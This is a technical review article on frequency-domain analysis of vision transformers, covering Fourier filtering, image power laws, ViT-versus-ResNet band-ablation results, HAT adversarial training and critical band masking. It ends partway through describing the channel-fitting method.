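# Frequency-domain analysis of vision transformers: what high- and low-frequency image content reveals about their representations

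## Images as sums of spatial frequencies, and how a vision transformer reads them

Frequency-domain analysis is a group of methods for finding out which parts of an image a neural network depends on. Every photograph has coarse content, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and fine content, such as hair or gravel. Researchers separate the two with the Fourier transform, then delete or disturb one of them in the network's input, or look for traces of it in the network's internal activity.

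*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Until then, most image recognition used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. ResNet is the best-known family of CNNs and the usual point of comparison. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that vision transformers capture fine detail less well than CNNs do. This idea is hard to test, partly because the literature uses "frequency" to mean both detail in the image and variation across the grid of patches inside the network. Researchers measure image frequency, the simpler of the two, on the pixels.

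### The Fourier transform of an image

A spatial frequency is a count of how often a brightness pattern repeats across an image. Stripes that go from light to dark and back ten times between the left edge and the right have a frequency of 10 cycles per image. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites an image as a sum of smooth striped waves like these, in many frequencies and directions. For a greyscale image $x$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, in the scaling that *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) adopts, the formula is

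$$\hat{x}(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

The pair $(u,v)$ specifies one wave, with $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ from left to right. The formula multiplies each pixel by the wave's value at that point and adds up the products, so the result is large when the image contains a lot of that wave and near zero when it contains little. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall. Power is amplitude squared, and in this scaling the powers of all the coefficients add up to the sum of the squared pixel values. For colour images, researchers either transform the red, green and blue channels separately or convert to greyscale first.

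The coefficient at $u=v=0$ belongs to a wave with no stripes. It is proportional to the image's mean brightness, and engineers call it the DC component, after direct current.

Published plots nearly always show amplitude or power and leave out phase. Brayer's teaching notes compare two images of 8-cycle stripes, one shifted sideways by half a cycle so that light and dark swap places. Their amplitude plots are identical and only the phases differ. In a photograph, the phases determine how thousands of waves line up, and without them the image can become completely unrecognisable, as the textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* points out. Power statistics therefore omit much of the information that makes an image recognisable.

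Software usually returns the coefficients with zero frequency in a corner. Moving it to the middle gives the centred spectrum, in which a coefficient's distance from the centre is its frequency and its angle is the direction of the wave. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so a 224 × 224 image, a common input size for vision transformers, holds at most 112 cycles along either axis. Diagonal waves, in the corners of the spectrum, reach about 158 cycles per image width.

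Filtering then takes three steps: transform the image, multiply the centred spectrum by a mask, and apply the inverse transform. Bai and colleagues do this with masks of ones and zeros. A mask that keeps only the coefficients near the centre is a low-pass filter, and one that keeps only the distant coefficients is a high-pass filter. A ring-shaped mask is a band-pass filter, and researchers often give its width in octaves, or doublings of frequency. A mask of all ones returns the original image exactly, because the transform loses no information. A high-pass mask normally deletes the DC component along with the other low frequencies, so the filtered image has a mean of zero, and the experimenter has to decide whether to add the original mean grey level back.

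If a model still classifies low-passed images correctly, the low band is sufficient for the task, but it may not be necessary. If the two bands carry overlapping information, the model might do just as well on the high band alone. Testing this requires removing the low band.

The DFT also treats the image as one tile in an endlessly repeating pattern. If the left and right sides of a photograph don't match, the seam between tiles acts as a sharp edge and adds high-frequency power that the scene doesn't contain. To address this, Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, multiply each image by a Hann window before applying the DFT. The window is a smooth function that peaks at the center and falls to zero at the borders. The drawback is that the middle of the image counts for more than its margins.

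### Shape, texture and edges

In a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, the frequencies up to 7 cycles per image show only a brown blur on a green one. If the image is 224 pixels wide, half a cycle at that cutoff spans 16 pixels, so features much narrower than this disappear. The higher frequencies contain the fur, the whiskers, the blades of grass and thin lines along the dog's outline.

Low frequencies are often equated with shape and high frequencies with texture. This is a rough guide at best, mainly because edges contain both. For example, the Fourier sum for a row of wide dark and light bars with sharp borders contains a wave at the frequency of the bars, plus waves at 3, 5, 7 and higher odd multiples of that frequency, up to the limit of the pixel grid. These have 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on of the first wave's amplitude. At each border, all the waves cross between dark and light in the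 same direction. Removing the high frequencies softens the border into a ramp, and removing the low frequencies leaves a thin line, but the border stays in the same place in both cases.

Bai and colleagues, following earlier work, associate edges and lines with high-frequency components. This is reasonable for the sharpness of an edge, but a network that recognises a dog in a high-pass filtered image may well be using the dog's outline, which is shape in the ordinary sense.

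Texture isn't confined to high frequencies either, because its frequency in cycles per image depends on how large the object is in the picture. A zebra that fills the frame might show 12 stripes, at 12 cycles per image. If the photographer steps back until the zebra takes up a quarter of the width, the same stripes are at 48 cycles per image. In a close-up photograph of a brick wall, the texture is at the low frequencies usually associated with shape.

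### The power law of natural images

Low frequencies carry far more power than high ones. Averaged over many photographs, the power of a coefficient falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this to 1987 and cites an explanation from a decade later, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains the law in terms of a camera, where zooming in or out leaves the statistics of the pictures essentially the same.

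The connection with zooming is easiest to see by counting octaves. Each octave of the centred spectrum is a ring with four times the area of the one before, so it has four times as many coefficients. Under the 1/f² law each of those coefficients has a quarter of the power. The two effects cancel, every octave carries the same total, and no scale is special. (Kitessa and Zhao write of an approximate 1/f power spectrum. That is right for amplitude, or for power summed around a thin ring, but the power of a single coefficient goes as 1/f².)

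An example gives a sense of the imbalance. In the spectrum of a 224-pixel image, draw a disc of radius 7 around the centre. It holds (7/112)², or about 0.4%, of the coefficients inside radius 112. From 1 to 7 cycles is 2.8 octaves and from 1 to 112 is 6.8, so with equal power in every octave the disc's share of the non-DC power is

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 112}\approx 0.41$$

Thus 1/256 of the coefficients account for about 41% of the contrast, measured as the variance of the pixel values. The logarithmic formula treats the spectrum as continuous. Summing the individual coefficients gives closer to 46%, because the few lowest-frequency ones contribute more than the formula estimates.

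The exponent of 2 is itself only approximate. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured it on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of the experiments on vision transformers use, and obtained 2.46. The fit to a straight line on logarithmic axes was almost perfect, though it covered only the range from 2% to 25% of the maximum frequency. For N-ImageNet, a version of the dataset for event cameras, which register changes in brightness and so produce something close to a drawing of edges, the exponent was 1.48. An older set of natural images by Ruderman gave 1.81, and as *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* recounts, the figure barely moved when he reduced every greyscale picture to pure black and white. These differences look small, but they change the worked example a good deal:

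| Images | Exponent | Share of non-DC power in the disc of radius 7 |
|---|---|---|
| N-ImageNet (event cameras) | 1.48 | 16% |
| Ruderman's natural images | 1.81 | 31% |
| The textbook law | 2 | 41% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.46 | 67% |

These shares are rough because they come from the same continuous formula and extend each law down to 1 cycle and up to 112. Still, 41% is probably too low for the photographs these models see. Individual pictures also vary around the average, enough that the image generator in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* uses a separate slope for each picture it produces. An experiment that deletes equal-looking bands may remove very unequal amounts of signal, which matters a great deal when comparing bands.

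### From patches to a class label

A CNN works outwards from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer starts with larger patches and lets all of them exchange information at once. Most frequency experiments use ViT-B/16, the "Base" size model from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with patches 16 pixels on a side.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, which makes 768 numbers. In a step called the linear embedding, the network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to produce a vector called a token, which also has 768 entries. Each place in the grid has its own learned vector, the position embedding, which the network adds to the token for that patch. The network also puts an extra token, the CLS token (for "classification"), at the front of the sequence. This token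 corresponds to no patch.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 identical-looking layers, each with its own weights. A layer has two parts. The first is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. From every token the network computes three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ sets a weight $a_{ij}$, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values:

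$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The weights are positive and sum to one. Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, describe the table of matches as an affinity matrix, with one score for every pair of tokens. ViT-B runs 12 such computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix. Since each head outputs a weighted average, some researchers argue that self-attention smooths away differences between tokens.

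The second part of a layer is a small two-stage network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. It works on each token separately, expanding the 768 entries to 3,072, applying a nonlinear function, and shrinking them back to 768. Both parts have a residual connection, so each one adds its result to the token it received and does not replace it:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z,\qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

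MSA is multi-head self-attention, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales each token first. The "$+\,z$" term carries each token's content directly to the next layer, so the detail in a patch can survive to the end unless some layer cancels it. After the last layer, the CLS token summarises the whole image, and a classifier predicts the label from it.

Little of this encodes the two-dimensional structure of images. Every layer of a CNN has local neighbourhoods built in, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, but a vision transformer has to learn from data which patches are adjacent. Their vision transformers accordingly scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation, and overtook them only when pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images. Heavier data augmentation has since closed that gap, and the ViT-B that Bai and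 colleagues trained on ImageNet alone slightly outscores a ResNet-101.

The same architecture can learn from different tasks. In supervised training, the network learns to predict the label a person gave each image. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that each image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. DINO uses no labels or captions. It trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, on different crops of the same image. Its successor, DINOv2, adds the task of filling in hidden patches.

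### Image frequency and token-grid frequency

Token-grid frequency describes how values vary across an image's patch tokens. Each token has 768 entries, or channels, and the values of one channel at the 196 patch positions form a 14-by-14 feature map. This map has its own DFT, whose DC component is the mean of that channel over all the patch tokens. By the two-samples-per-cycle rule, the map's highest frequency along an axis is 7 cycles per image, compared with 112 for the pixels.

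The finer detail doesn't have to vanish. It has to go somewhere other than the arrangement of tokens, and the only other place is the channels within each token. In ViT-B/16 there is room for it, since 768 numbers go into the linear embedding and 768 come out. If the learned matrix is invertible, one could recover every pixel of the patch from its token. Training might still shrink some directions almost to nothing, so whether a particular model keeps its detail is an empirical matter, but the sizes don't force any loss. Other models at 224 pixels differ in this respect:

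| Model | Token grid | Highest whole-cycle token-grid frequency | Numbers per patch | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 7 | 768 | 768 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 7 × 7 | 3 | 3,072 | 768 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16 × 16 | 8 | 588 | 1,024 |

The 32-pixel patches have four times as many numbers as their tokens can hold, so their embedding must discard some information. The 14-pixel patches have fewer numbers than their tokens can hold.

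The spatial frequency of an image can be very different from the frequency of its token grid. Suppose the input to ViT-B/16 is a pattern of vertical stripes at 56 cycles per image, so that each cycle is 4 pixels wide. Every 16-pixel patch contains exactly four cycles, starting at the same point of the wave, so all 196 patches are identical. The linear embedding therefore produces identical tokens, before position embeddings are added. The token grid has all its content in the DC component, even though the image contains only high-frequency content.

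If the stripes instead have 15 cycles per image, the pattern advances by 15/14 of a cycle from one patch to the next. A whole cycle makes no difference, so the effective shift is 1/14 of a cycle. Over the 14 patches in a row, these shifts add up to one full cycle, so every channel that responds to the stripes varies at a token-grid frequency of 1. Image frequencies above 7 cycles per image fold back into the range from 0 to 7, which is called aliasing. Below 7, the image frequency and the token-grid frequency are equal at the embedding, so a grating of 5 cycles produces a token-grid frequency of 5.

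In later layers, token-grid frequencies correspond even less closely to pixel frequencies. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, for example, a channel that responds to fur will be high over the dog and low over the lawn. It varies slowly across the token grid, even though the network can only detect fur from fine detail in the pixels. Removing high token-grid frequencies would barely change this channel, so showing that a layer acts as a low-pass filter on tokens does not by itself show that the layer loses fine image detail.

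### Four kinds of measurement

Experiments on vision transformers differ in where they intervene and in whether they measure frequencies in the image or across the token grid. Band ablation uses the masking procedure above to remove a band of frequencies from the input image, then records how the model's output changes. Noise experiments keep all the image's frequencies and add random noise in one band, increasing its strength until the model begins to fail. Decoding experiments freeze the model and fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, to its internal features to test whether the probe can recover how much power the input image had in a given band. The remaining approach applies the Fourier transform to the feature maps and tracks how their variation across the token grid changes from layer to layer.

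## Testing on filtered images: ViT-B against ResNet on ImageNet

Bai and colleagues suggest that vision transformers need more training data than CNNs because self-attention between patches handles fine detail, such as edges and lines, less well than convolution does. If so, a transformer should do worse than a CNN on photographs with the low frequencies removed and only the fine detail left. Frequency here means image frequency, because the filters act on the pixels.

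Bai and colleagues compared three networks on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. On the unaltered photographs, ViT-B/16's first choice of label was correct 82.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for ResNet-101 and 79.8% for ResNet-50. ViT-B has 86.6 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. The networks had been trained on unfiltered photographs with the same data augmentations (random alterations of the training images), and Bai and colleagues filtered only the test images.

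### The masks

Each filter has a size $S$. A larger $S$ lets through more low frequencies in the low-pass case and more high frequencies in the high-pass case. The low-pass mask in the paper keeps the coefficient in row $i$ and column $j$ of the centred spectrum if

$$\min\left(\left|i-\tfrac{H}{2}\right|,\ \left|j-\tfrac{W}{2}\right|\right)\le\tfrac{S}{2}$$

and sets all others to zero. $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, so the two terms are the coefficient's distances from the centre along the two axes, in cycles per image. The high-pass mask keeps a coefficient if the same minimum is greater than $(\min(H,W)-S)/2$.

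A low-pass filter should require both distances to be small, but the minimum in this formula is small whenever either one is. The mask therefore keeps a cross whose horizontal and vertical strips run to the edge of the spectrum. Replacing min() with max() would correct this and make the mask a central square.

The choice greatly changes how many coefficients the filter keeps. With $S=56$ on a 224-pixel image, the cross contains 44% of the coefficients and the square 6.5%. For a high-pass filter of the same size, the printed formula keeps four blocks in the corners of the spectrum, with 6% of the coefficients, while max() would keep a frame around the edge, with 43%.

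Vertical stripes at 100 cycles per image are close to the finest pattern that 224 pixels can hold. They don't vary from top to bottom, so one of their two distances is zero. At every size, the printed low-pass filter therefore leaves them untouched and the printed high-pass filter removes them. If Bai and colleagues ran the masks as printed, their "low-pass" images still had sharp vertical and horizontal edges, and their "high-pass" images had only detail that is fine in both directions, such as diagonal hatching.

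A misprint seems more likely, since the paper describes what the filters keep simply as the low- and high-frequency components. But min() appears in both formulas and the text doesn't define the masks any other way, so it is unclear which version produced the published curves.

In either version, the formula does not restore the DC component after high-pass filtering. The filter acts on the red, green and blue channels separately, so the image loses its average colour as well as its average brightness.

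### What each curve tests

The results fit the prediction if the masks were squares. ViT-B beat both ResNets on low-pass images and lost to both on high-pass images. Bai and colleagues plotted the results as lines without giving values, so the plots show the order of the models but not the exact gaps between them.

The high-pass curve shows how well a network can classify images from fine detail alone, and the low-pass curve shows whether the network needs that detail. A network could do well on both tests if either band alone were enough, or badly on both if it needed the two together.

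The curves support the conclusion that ViT-B gets less out of fine detail alone than the ResNets do, and depends on it less when the rest of the image is present. They don't establish the broader claim that vision transformers are "less effective in capturing" high frequencies. ViT-B might detect a cat's whiskers but give them little weight unless the colours and layout of the scene also suggest a cat. A high-pass filter removes the colours and layout, so accuracy would fall even though the network still represents the whiskers. A network may also fail on high-pass images simply because they look unlike its training images.

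ViT-B is 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on unfiltered images, which complicates the low-pass result. It would lead on mildly blurred images even if both networks lost the same number of points. ResNet-101 is a fairer comparison because it trails ViT-B by only 0.4 points on unfiltered images. The high-pass result is more striking because ViT-B is the least accurate of the three networks on fine detail alone, despite being the most accurate on unfiltered images.

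The difference between the two families is also a matter of degree. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) found that CNNs, too, are biased toward low- and middle-frequency components over high-frequency ones. ResNets may get more information from high frequencies than ViT-B does and still rely mainly on lower ones.

### Other low-pass comparisons

Two other groups filtered the input of vision transformers at about the same time. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet test images and plotted the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply for the ResNets and much less for the transformers. The group concluded that transformers' predictions depend far less on high-frequency information. Low-pass filtering is the right test for this claim because it measures whether high frequencies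 are necessary. The group didn't run the high-pass test, so their result doesn't show whether a transformer can recognise objects from fine detail alone.

Ghiasi and colleagues used public checkpoints from several sources, so their models differ in more than architecture. Their CNNs came from a standard software library. They report a clean accuracy of 84.2% for their ViT-B/16, well above the 82.0% that Bai and colleagues reached by training on ImageNet alone with a strong recipe. This suggests that the ViT-B/16 checkpoint was pretrained on a larger dataset. Some of the resilience that Ghiasi and colleagues attribute to transformers could come from the extra data.

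Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) had already applied both filters to a smaller ImageNet-compatible set of images in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. CNNs lost accuracy faster under low-pass filtering and transformers lost it faster under high-pass filtering, the same pattern that Bai and colleagues found. Under severe low-pass filtering, the larger transformer ViT-L/16 even overtook a ResNet-50 pretrained on a huge collection of hashtagged photographs. The ResNet had scored 96.3% on the unfiltered images, against 89.3% for the transformer, and it stayed ahead under mild low-pass filtering.

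They also tested MLP-Mixer, an architecture with neither convolution nor self-attention. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, as ViT-B/16 does, but mixes information between them with fully connected layers. Its curves had the same shape as those of the CNNs, not the transformers, which suggests that cutting the image into patches is not what makes a network weak on fine detail.

Either self-attention or the difference in training data could explain the result. The main ViTs in the study were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, while the Mixers were trained only on the standard ImageNet set of 1.3 million. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with publicly available models it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture.

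### Changing the training and keeping the backbone

The best evidence on this point comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested several versions of ViT-B on images filtered in the same way. One version was trained with knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher" network's answers as well as from the true labels. The teacher was a CNN called RegNetY-16GF, and half of the student's training loss came from the true label and half from the class the teacher chose. Accuracy on unfiltered photographs rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, which Bai and colleagues attribute mainly to better performance on the high-frequency components.

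Training with a CNN teacher added no convolution to the student, so it could represent whatever it learned about fine detail with patches and self-attention. The original ViT-B's weakness on high-pass images is therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture. With the transformer Swin-B as the teacher, the student reached 82.8% and gained less on high-pass images than with the CNN. This suggests that a CNN teacher helps specifically with fine detail, although the two teachers also differ in other ways.

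Data augmentation produced an even clearer result. Bai and colleagues started with a ViT-B trained without strong augmentation, which scored 76.7%, and added one technique at a time. CutMix replaces a random region of a training image with a piece of another image, Mixup blends two whole images, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotation, shearing and colour changes. CutMix helped most on low-pass images, followed by Mixup and then RandAugment, and the order was reversed on high-pass images.

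The table lists these results and those of two pretraining experiments. In one, ViT-B learned to classify a larger set of labelled images. In the other, SimMIM, it learned to fill in hidden parts of images without using labels.

| Change to the training of ViT-B | Clean accuracy | Reported effect on filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| CNN teacher | 82.0% → 83.6% | Gains mainly on high-pass images |
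| Swin-B teacher | 82.0% → 82.8% | Gains less on high-pass images than with the CNN teacher |
| CutMix | 76.7% → 80.8% | Best of the three augmentations on low-pass, worst on high-pass |
| Mixup | 76.7% → 79.9% | Second on both |
| RandAugment | 76.7% → 78.8% | Worst of the three on low-pass, best on high-pass |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-22K | 76.7% → 84.5% | Better use of high frequencies |
| SimMIM pretraining | 76.7% → 83.8% | Better use of high frequencies, more so than with ImageNet-22K |

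Every row of the table uses the same architecture, but the high-pass curve differs between rows, so part of the "transformer" effect must depend on how the transformer was trained. High-pass accuracy is also a poor guide to overall accuracy. Of the three augmentations, RandAugment gives the best result on high-pass images but the smallest improvement on unfiltered ones.

Bai and colleagues also compared ViT-B with three modified transformers of similar size. ConViT-B (82.3% accuracy on clean images) has attention layers that start out behaving like convolutions. Swin-B (83.5%) and Twins-SVT-L (83.7%) begin with small patches and merge them in deeper layers. All three performed about as well as ViT-B on low-pass images and better on high-pass images.

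Swin-B starts from patches 4 pixels wide instead of 16, so one might suppose that patch size explains its advantage. ConViT-B uses 16-pixel patches, however, and still improves on ViT-B. Its clean accuracy is only 0.3 points higher, so a general improvement in accuracy is an unlikely explanation too. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that architecture matters, and it points to local processing as the helpful ingredient. It also means that a result for ViT-B doesn't automatically extend to other vision transformers. (Bai and colleagues suggest that stacked self-attention layers act as a low-pass filter, citing a theorem, but the theorem is about token-grid frequency.)

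### Matching the recipes

A fair comparison of architectures would hold the whole training recipe constant, including the augmentations, the number of passes through the data (epochs), the optimiser and the regularisation. Bai and colleagues matched the augmentations in their main comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a ResNet-50 with the same 79.8% accuracy that trained for 800 epochs, while ViT-B trained for 300. If the filtering experiment used this ResNet-50, it compared combinations of architecture and training rather than architectures alone. The longer training may still be right for a CNN, since each architecture has its own best recipe.

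*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Augmenting the training images with colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced this tendency, while random cropping increased it. Replacing convolution with self-attention made no substantial difference. The study's models predate ViT-B, and texture isn't the same as high-frequency content, but the result makes it risky to attribute a difference between ViT-B and ResNet to attention when their training recipes also differ.

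Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) quantified the effect of the recipe in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They smoothed away the texture in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. The networks included two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with basic augmentations and one with a modern recipe, and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN whose design borrows from transformers.

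| Model | Type | Parameters | Share of accuracy kept without texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | CNN | 25.6 million | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | CNN | 25.6 million | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 28.6 million | 91.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | CNN | 28.6 million | 92.5% |
| Swin | Transformer | 87.8 million | 90.6% |
| ViT | Transformer | 86.6 million | 92.1% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 86.6 million | 92.6% |

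The standard ResNet-50 is 12.6 points behind ViT. The modern recipe recovers 7.2 of those points (57%) with no change in architecture. ConvNeXtV2, also a CNN, closes the gap entirely with a third of the parameters. With 800 images, differences of about a point are too small to interpret, so the best CNNs and the transformers are effectively level.

This experiment used a bilateral filter rather than a Fourier mask. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths fur and gravel but preserves strong edges. Burgert and colleagues found that it left about half of the high-frequency energy in the images. The table therefore shows how much the networks depend on texture. A low-pass filter, which also blurs edges, might show a different gap between them. The test images were limited to those that a standard ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. This favours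 the ResNet on the original photographs and could make any loss from filtering look larger.

Even with these limits, the result weakens the low-pass half of the contrast between transformers and CNNs. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ResNets depend on high frequencies, but a CNN with a newer design and training may depend on them no more than a transformer does. The high-pass half has had less scrutiny. No one appears to have published a repeat of the paired test on ConvNeXt, on DeiT III (a later training recipe for plain vision transformers), or on the backbones of 2025 and 2026, or a version that matches the full recipe across the two families.

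### Adversarial training in one frequency band

Bai and colleagues went on to ask whether they could improve ViT-B by working on its weak band. Their method uses adversarial examples, which are images with a small perturbation calculated to make the network fail. In adversarial training, the network learns to classify these altered images correctly along with the clean ones. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the network with weights $\theta$ minimises

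$$L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\alpha\,L(\theta,x+M(\delta),y)+\beta\,L_{kl}(\theta,x+M(\delta),x)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. Inside the brackets, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $M$ is a filter that confines it to one frequency band. The $\alpha$ term penalises wrong answers on the altered image, and the $\beta$ term penalises differences between the network's outputs on the altered and clean images. The limit $\epsilon$ was 2/255, so no pixel value in $\delta$ could exceed 2 in magnitude on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The procedure finds a damaging $\delta$ in three small steps, each chosen to raise the loss. ViT-B trained this way for 200 epochs, then on clean images alone for another 100.

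| Training of ViT-B | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0% |
| With low-frequency perturbations | 81.9% |
| With high-frequency perturbations | 83.0% |
| With perturbations at all frequencies | 83.2% |

The high-frequency version also did better than the baseline on high-pass images. Because adversarial perturbations in these models already concentrate at high frequencies, Bai and colleagues dropped the filter from the final method. They called it HAT, for its use of adversarial training to improve ViT models on high-frequency components.

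Adversarial training takes a lot of extra computation, which might account for some of the improvement. Bai and colleagues checked this by training ViT-B normally for longer. At 690 epochs, which takes as much computation as HAT, it reached 82.4%, reducing HAT's advantage from 1.2 points to 0.8. But extra computation can't explain the difference between the bands, because the low-frequency version used the same procedure and gained nothing.

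This result fits the explanation that weak use of high frequencies had been limiting ViT-B's accuracy, and so does the pattern across architectures. HAT added 1.2 points to ViT-B, 0.5 to Swin-B and 0.4 to ResNet-50, so the networks that were already better on high-pass images gained less. Ceiling effects can't easily account for ResNet-50's small gain, because it had the lowest starting accuracy of the three. But there are several reasons to doubt that these results prove the explanation.

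The low- and high-frequency perturbations may not have been equally strong relative to the image content. Both filters had size 10. With square masks, this confines the low-frequency perturbations to 5 cycles per image and below, and the high-frequency ones to waves above 107 cycles, at the edge of the spectrum. Photographs have most of their power at the lowest frequencies, so a change of 2 steps in 255 hardly alters them there. Near 107 cycles they have so little power that the same change may be as large as the original content. The low-frequency version might have failed because its perturbations were too weak to affect what the network learned. The experiment also omits everything between 5 and 107 cycles, where most of the visible detail in a photograph lies.

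A further difficulty is that adversarial training rewards a network for giving the same answer when the perturbed content changes, so one would expect it to make the network rely less on the finest detail. Bai and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by adding single waves of fixed strength to the validation images. The original ViT-B was highly sensitive to the higher-frequency waves, and HAT made it more resistant. They displayed only the central 63 × 63 coefficients, so "high" here means up to 31 cycles per image along an axis, little more than a quarter of the full range. Evidently, fine patterns can easily disturb a network even when it is poor at recognising objects from them. HAT may have helped by removing a source of error, and the better high-pass accuracy may have been a side effect.

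The comparison of augmentations also counts against a simple link between ViT-B's high-frequency weakness and its clean accuracy. If poor use of fine detail were the main limit on clean accuracy, the augmentation that most improved high-pass accuracy should also have most improved clean accuracy. That augmentation was RandAugment, and it improved clean accuracy the least. High-frequency weakness could still lower clean accuracy, but other weaknesses must lower it more.

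HAT also behaves in some respects like a general-purpose regulariser, a technique that discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. It improved ViT-B by 7.1 points when the training set was only an eighth of ImageNet. Regularisers usually help most when data are scarce, though Bai and colleagues suggest that a small dataset makes the high-frequency weakness worse. HAT raised ViT-B's accuracy from 21.8% to 24.7% on Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the photographs' textures with those of other pictures. A network that had only learned to rely more on fine texture should have done worse on these images.

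## Adding noise to one frequency band at a time: humans and 76 networks

Critical band masking adds random noise to one frequency band of an image, whereas filtering removes content. The method is useful because noise should impair performance most at the frequencies an observer relies on. People and networks can do the same task, so their results can be compared directly. The noise is added to the pixels, so frequency here again means image frequency.

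The idea comes from hearing research, where Harvey Fletcher described it in 1940. A listener tries to detect a tone while noise plays. Only noise near the tone in pitch hides it, so the experimenter can vary the noise's pitch to map the range that interferes with the tone, called the critical band. Critical bands are narrow for low pitches and progressively wider for high ones (*BASENet*, 2026). Lin (2016) mentions audio compression and cochlear implants as practical uses of masking.

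In 1994 Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli used a letter instead of a tone and varied the noise's spatial frequency instead of its pitch. They found that people identify letters using a single narrow band of spatial frequencies, which vision scientists call a channel. Later work measured its width as 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves and found a similar channel across alphabets, fonts and sizes. Photographs contain objects and features of many sizes, so one might expect people to use a wider band for them.

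### The task

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on 16-class ImageNet. This dataset sorts ImageNet photographs into everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck, because the original 1,000 labels are too many for volunteers to memorise. They cropped each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, converted it to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 20% so that they could add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.

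The noise had one of five strengths (a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16) and occupied one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The four nonzero strengths in seven bands, plus the noise-free case, make 29 distinct conditions. The 1,100 test images gave about 31 for each combination of strength and band.

The volunteers, recruited online, clicked one of 16 buttons with no time limit. The networks included ResNets and many other CNNs, self-supervised models, vision transformers, and a series of ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of adversarial training.

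When a network's true accuracy is near 50%, an estimate from only 31 images has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance can easily move the point at which accuracy appears to cross 50%.

### From accuracy to a channel

For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They converted these thresholds to whole-number levels: 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. A high level therefore means high sensitivity. They then numbered the bands from 0 to 6 and fitted a bell curve to the seven levels:

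$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The channel's three properties come from the fitted height $A$, midpoint $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4},\qquad \text{centre}=1.75\times 2^{\mu},\qquad \text{peak sensitivity}=2^{A-4}$$

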